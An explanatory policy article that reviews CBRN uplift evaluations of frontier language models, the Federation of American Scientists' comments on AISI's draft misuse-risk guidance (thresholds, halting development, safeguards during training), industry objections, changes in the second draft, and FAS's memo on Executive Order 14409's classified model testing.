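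In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights set their thresholds for material uplift before collecting data. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans, 139 of them in biology and the rest in the chemical, radiological and nuclear domains. They compared a pre-release model with internet search alone, and experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Uplift counted as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one.

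The model gave no material uplift in biology, although graders rated its instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of cases, above the study's 10% threshold for that measure. Only the radiological results showed material uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the model did not exceed the thresholds in a repeat test.

Setting a threshold in advance stops a developer from moving it after seeing the results, but does not show that the threshold is right. On OpenAI's scale of 1 to 10, Amazon's rule would require an increase of 0.9 points, and the experts in OpenAI's study gained 0.88. Nothing known about biological attacks suggests that danger begins between those two figures. Gupta and colleagues had a better basis for another of their thresholds, which compared the plans' estimated chances of success with the record of past attacks, but that record is short.

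Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller trial, in which 20 participants used either Beam, the company's new open-weight model, or Kimi K3, an existing model. The median score was zero in both groups. This is some evidence that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, but a test is poor at detecting small differences when at least half of each group scores zero. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it can't show how much either model helps.

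Without an agreed threshold, some developers have chosen to act before they have proof of danger. OpenAI states in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It later classed ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code, as having "High capability" in biology. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that this meant OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices cause biological harm. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) similarly advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to consider beforehand which results would lead them to use those safeguards.

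## When to stop development, and which safeguards to build in

FAS's second request was about what a developer should do when a model becomes too dangerous and adequate safeguards aren't ready. FAS found AISI's wording inconsistent. Under Practice 2.2 of the first draft, which covers planning for every kind of misuse, a developer would "plan to adjust deployment or development strategies". Under Practice 3.2, which covers theft, it would "adjust or halt further development" until it had the risk under control. FAS thought the difference could confuse developers and weaken their response.

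### The wording on halting development

FAS wanted AISI to use "adjust or halt" throughout. A developer following Practice 2.2 would then plan to "adjust or halt further development or deployment" if misuse risk became unacceptable before adequate safeguards were available. This is a modest change, because the developer could still choose to adjust. It would also leave Practice 2.2 weaker than Practice 3.2, because FAS's version has no condition for resuming work. Under Practice 3.2, the developer has to bring the risk of theft within its own thresholds before returning to its original plans.

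AISI may have had a reason to be stricter about theft. A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't get it back. With most other misuse, the developer can finish the model but keep it private or offer it only to a few trusted customers. This still carries risk, since employees could abuse a private model, and a company that has paid for an expensive training run will be under pressure to release the result.

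FAS also overlooked the last row of Appendix B, the draft's table of example safeguards, which is headed "Stop development if a model displays significant misuse risk." There, AISI suggests that if other practical safeguards are insufficient, "it may be appropriate" to change the development plan significantly or not to develop the model at all. The first draft therefore already listed stopping as an example safeguard, but not as something a developer would plan for under Practice 2.2.

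FAS also complained that AISI gave no clear criteria for when a risk is "adequately managed" during development. It asked AISI to add "a decision-making framework for determining when risks have become truly unmanageable" to the suggested documentation for Practice 2.2. The framework would consider how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and whether the developer can feasibly reduce it.

Developers following the first draft would already set a risk threshold for each threat profile (Practice 2.1) and record what they would do if their safeguards proved inadequate (Practice 2.2). FAS's main addition is to consider whether adequate safeguards are feasible. Suppose a half-trained model exceeds its developer's threshold for help with cyberattacks. If the developer plans to offer the model through an API and will have a filter for dangerous requests ready before launch, it can probably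 continue training under tight security. If it plans to publish the parameters, users could remove the filter, so the developer would have to change its release plan or stop training.

FAS does not explain how to weigh the three factors, and each company would write its own framework. But an outsider with a copy of it could at least check whether the company followed it.

### The precedents FAS cites

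To support the firmer wording, FAS cites NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to AI risks. According to the passage FAS quotes, when an AI system presents the highest risk, such as imminent or catastrophic harm, its developer should safely stop building and deploying it until the danger is low enough. NIST had therefore already used stronger language than AISI did in Practice 2.2. But the framework is less useful for deciding when to stop. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, had complained to NIST that the framework lacked guidance on tolerable risk thresholds, so developers could comply without meaningfully reducing substantial risks.

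The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, are better support for adding "halt" to Practice 2.2. The signatories agreed to set out what they would do if a model's risks reached thresholds defined in advance. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Adding "halt" would have added little to what these companies had already promised.

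FAS also cites a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett on coordinated pausing, in which several AI developers would stop work together, and takes from it the need for clear thresholds and decision criteria. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, also sent AISI comments on the draft. They distinguish *risk thresholds*, defined by the probability and severity of harm, from *capability thresholds*, defined by what a model can do and whether adequate safeguards are in place. More cautious than FAS, they argue that risk thresholds should not determine whether a developer releases a model, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable.

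In a hypothetical example, a developer decides that its model may add no more than $100 million a year to losses from cyberattacks. It estimates that between 20 and 200 criminal groups would use the model, each causing between $1 million and $10 million in extra losses. The total could be anywhere from $20 million to $2 billion, so the developer can't tell whether it has crossed its threshold. A capability threshold might instead be whether the model can break into a certain test network without human help. Testers can check that directly, but someone still has to judge that the danger becomes unacceptable at that point.

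Schuett and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to make that judgment, and capability thresholds to decide about releases. This would make FAS's request easier to carry out, because a developer could plan to halt if a model reached a given capability before the matching safeguards were ready, without estimating the total harm each time.

### Safeguards during development

FAS's third request asked for more detail on how to make a model safer while building it. FAS thought Appendix B's row on training was notably thin compared with AISI's advice on security and detecting misuse. This isn't obvious from the table itself. The training row has three suggestions: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to have less harmful knowledge or to refuse harmful requests, and making those protections harder to remove through further training. The row on detecting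 and blocking misuse has only two. The criticism is fairer to the draft as a whole, which has separate objectives for theft and monitoring after release but none for safer training.

FAS suggested filling part of the gap by citing NIST's Generative AI Profile, which recommends that developers document how they curate training data and have policies on its collection, retention and quality. FAS also pointed to the profile's advice on monitoring generated content in real time, though this seems more useful after release than during development.

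It then proposed two new safeguards for Appendix B. The first was repeated safety testing throughout development, which drew on a risk-management profile by Barrett and colleagues (2023). They recommend identifying risks early and again at each new stage. Developers of larger models would analyse the model, customise it, analyse it again and customise it differently before deployment. The analysis includes stress testing and red-teaming.

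Repeated testing matters most when a developer can't predict what a model will be able to do. Suppose training takes 100 days and the model becomes able to help with serious cyberattacks on day 35. A developer that tests every 20 days could find out on day 40. One that tests only at the end would spend another 60 days improving a model that its security might not protect.

FAS was only partly right to say that the draft lacked specific recommendations on testing during development. AISI had suggested, under Practice 1.3, that developers consider measuring capabilities periodically during development, but only if their forecasts were uncertain and the model might pose significant risk. FAS wanted this testing to be routine.

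The other safeguard FAS proposed was to develop and release models in stages, with a risk assessment before each increase in a model's capabilities or in the number of people with access. FAS based this on Solaiman's "gradient of release" (2023), which it described as a phased approach to deployment. Appendix B of AISI's draft already suggested monitoring a model with a limited audience and gradually giving more people access. It had no equivalent for staged development, in which a company would pause at set points before making the model more capable.

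### Industry's case for flexibility

NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet businesses, directly attacked the idea of stopping development. It quoted the heading in Appendix B and argued that if Americans had applied this approach to earlier technologies, much of the country's industrial base would not exist. NetChoice left out the text beside the heading, in which AISI says only that stopping may be appropriate when other safeguards fail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated its general opposition to any pause in AI innovation, arguing that other countries would move ahead without the United States.

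The Frontier Model Forum took no position on halting development or on thresholds, even though several of its members had signed the Seoul commitments. It stressed that the science of AI safety was immature and that best practices would have to change as knowledge improved. The AI Alliance did not discuss halting either, but objected that AISI expected developers to apply safety protocols that did not yet exist. It wanted NIST to recommend research into them first. SIIA's proposal to label some practices "aspirational" came from the same concern.

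SIIA and NetChoice also doubted that the guidance would remain voluntary. SIIA pointed out that Colorado had incorporated NIST guidance into its AI law. NetChoice added that federal agencies often require contractors to follow NIST standards, that courts consult them when deciding whether a company was negligent, and that investors and insurers increasingly expect compliance. If they are right, a recommendation to halt development could have legal consequences even for a company that never agreed to follow it.

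The AI Alliance considered much of Objectives 5 and 6 a poor fit for open-weight models, because developers have so little control over them after release. SIIA expected Objective 5, on managing risk before deployment, to be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for a developer of open models, because people would take "managing" risk to mean reducing harm to zero. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024) complained that AISI had treated open-source AI as an inconvenient afterthought.

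AISI had made some allowance for this. Under Practice 6.2, for example, developers who could not reduce access to a model would plan how misuse should affect their future releases. Nobody can recall a published model, which is a reason to be stricter before publication. Schuett and colleagues also wanted separate treatment for open models. They thought that developers of open models should assess risks more extensively and should not publish any model more capable than all existing ones.

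SIIA, the AI Alliance and the Chamber all wanted AISI to give more responsibility to other companies in the supply chain. The AI Alliance observed that the same technical task can carry very different risks. Its example was summarising, which is harmless for a restaurant's lunch options but more sensitive for potential terrorist threats. The company that builds the application knows what it is for, but the model's original developer may not. This is a good argument for sharing responsibility after release, but it is weaker during training, when the original developer may be the only one able to stop.

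The industry groups are right that a strict rule tied to an unreliable estimate could needlessly stop useful work. It could also encourage developers to set generous thresholds or avoid tests that might trigger a halt. But a company that decides what to do only after finding a problem will already have committed money, staff and a launch date to the model, and can nearly always find an adjustment that falls short of stopping. Planning in advance gives some protection against this. FAS asked for a plan that included halting as an option and left each company to define unacceptable risk, so most of the objections to a strict rule don't apply to its proposal. The legal worry still applies, but the companies that signed in Seoul had already accepted much of that legal risk.

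### Changes in the second draft

AISI moved away from FAS's position on halting. In the main text of the second draft, AISI uses "halt" only under Practice 3.2, where developers who learn of an increased risk of unauthorized access (the new term for theft and similar breaches) "adjust or halt further development" until they have managed that risk adequately. AISI no longer mentions developers' risk thresholds there. Under Practice 2.2, developers now create processes for adjusting their plans and their approach to development or deployment "as necessary", and AISI has dropped the condition that misuse risk has become unacceptable.

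AISI also removed the practice of setting an unacceptable level of risk. In the new Practice 2.1, it asks developers to match each capability they expect a model to have with safeguards, and to explain why those safeguards are adequate. This resembles the capability thresholds that Schuett and colleagues recommended, but developers don't have to specify how capable a model must be before it needs a given safeguard. They still consider their "risk tolerances", and under Practice 5.3 they record why a release falls within them.

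Removing the threshold changed the margin of safety, which FAS had praised. In the first draft, the margin separated the estimated risk from the most risk the developer would tolerate. It now separates the estimate from the risk the developer anticipates in the real world, so a developer can allow for error in its estimate without saying how much risk would be too much. Under Practice 5.3 in the first draft, a developer that couldn't manage the risk of a release would consider modifying, delaying or cancelling it, but AISI has since dropped cancelling from the options.

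In a change closer to what FAS wanted, the suggested documentation for Practice 2.2 now includes "concrete steps to take" if later measurements show that safeguards are inadequate. Developers could include a framework for deciding when to stop development, although AISI doesn't ask for one.

FAS got nearly everything it requested on testing. Under Practice 4.1, developers evaluate a model during training, after training and once it is part of a larger system, whether or not their forecasts were uncertain. Practice 1.1 adds the option of giving experts access to unfinished versions. AISI refers to the Generative AI Profile several times as companion guidance, but does not specifically mention the items on training data that FAS listed.

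Industry got more caveats and a new section on the supply chain. Organisations can now meet the objectives in a manner "they deem appropriate and proportionate", and how they do so may vary with their size and resources. AISI also warns that safeguards are often brittle, since a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it. Either side could cite that warning, as a reason not to expect too much of developers or as a reason to have a plan for when safeguards fail.

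The supply-chain section assigns roles to eight groups, from cloud companies to the general public. For example, cloud companies can help protect a model's parameters. Sites that host models can ban harmful uses in their terms of service and monitor for them. Companies that adapt a model are responsible for managing the risks of their own applications. The guidance is still mainly meant for initial developers.

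### Appendix B in the two drafts

AISI reorganised the table of safeguards as well as adding to it:

| Type of safeguard | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Filter dangerous data; reduce harmful knowledge or capabilities, or train the model to refuse; make protections hard to remove | Keeps filtering, refusals and resistance to removal; adds "machine unlearning" to reduce harmful knowledge; no longer mentions reducing capabilities |
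| Detecting and blocking misuse | Monitor with automated classifiers and human review; block unsafe requests and restrict offenders | Adds a way to report misuse of downloadable models, and work with hosting platforms against versions intended for misuse |
| Access to capabilities | Restrict risky uses and staff access; withdraw a model that shows "significant" misuse risk in use | Keeps these, but the risk that prompts withdrawal is now "sufficiently extreme"; adds learning from the misuse of weaker systems |
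| Access to parameters | Separate row on publishing parameters, further training by customers and internal access | No separate row; AISI moves these points to the rows on access and staged release |
| Staged release | One suggestion, under access: start with a limited audience and expand | Separate row; adds offering a model through an API before publishing its parameters |
| Work with other organisations | No row | New row on fixing vulnerabilities, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preventing fraud |
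| Stopping development | Change the plan significantly, or do not develop the model | Change the plan significantly, including delaying development if necessary |

The new row on staged release covers half of FAS's proposal. It includes giving more people access to a finished model, but not checkpoints before making a model more capable. The training row is only slightly more detailed than before. The last row still has a heading about stopping, but the most drastic step AISI now describes under it is a delay.

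In its March 2025 comment, the Center for AI Policy asked AISI to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Otherwise, a company could look at its results and then choose a level that its model passes. The change would have restored much of the old Practice 2.1.

### FAS on Executive Order 14409

By 2026 the federal government was setting its own threshold, for a narrower purpose. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as directing agencies to protect government infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier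 models". Developers who volunteer to take part are asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who receive it before everyone else.

In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), FAS called for credible ways to evaluate frontier systems and safeguards against their misuse. One of the two recommendations in an FAS memo on the order is independent assessment. The NSA helps write the tests and decides which models meet the threshold, so nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. FAS proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and report whether a model exceeds each threshold, falls below it or remains undetermined. The NSA director would keep the final decision. FAS suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million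 a year after that.

These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, which is an advantage over assessors paid by a developer. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would assign and fund the work.

FAS also recommends that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after a public comment period. It fears that without them, early access will go to well-connected companies and smaller operators of critical infrastructure will miss out. The tests would stay classified. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests adding a public measure, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether the government will review their model.

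In the memo, as in 2024, FAS wants decision-makers to set out their criteria in advance, but this time the criteria determine who gets early access to a powerful model. The memo's proposals on assessment and trusted partners do not include a rule for when a developer should stop building such a model.
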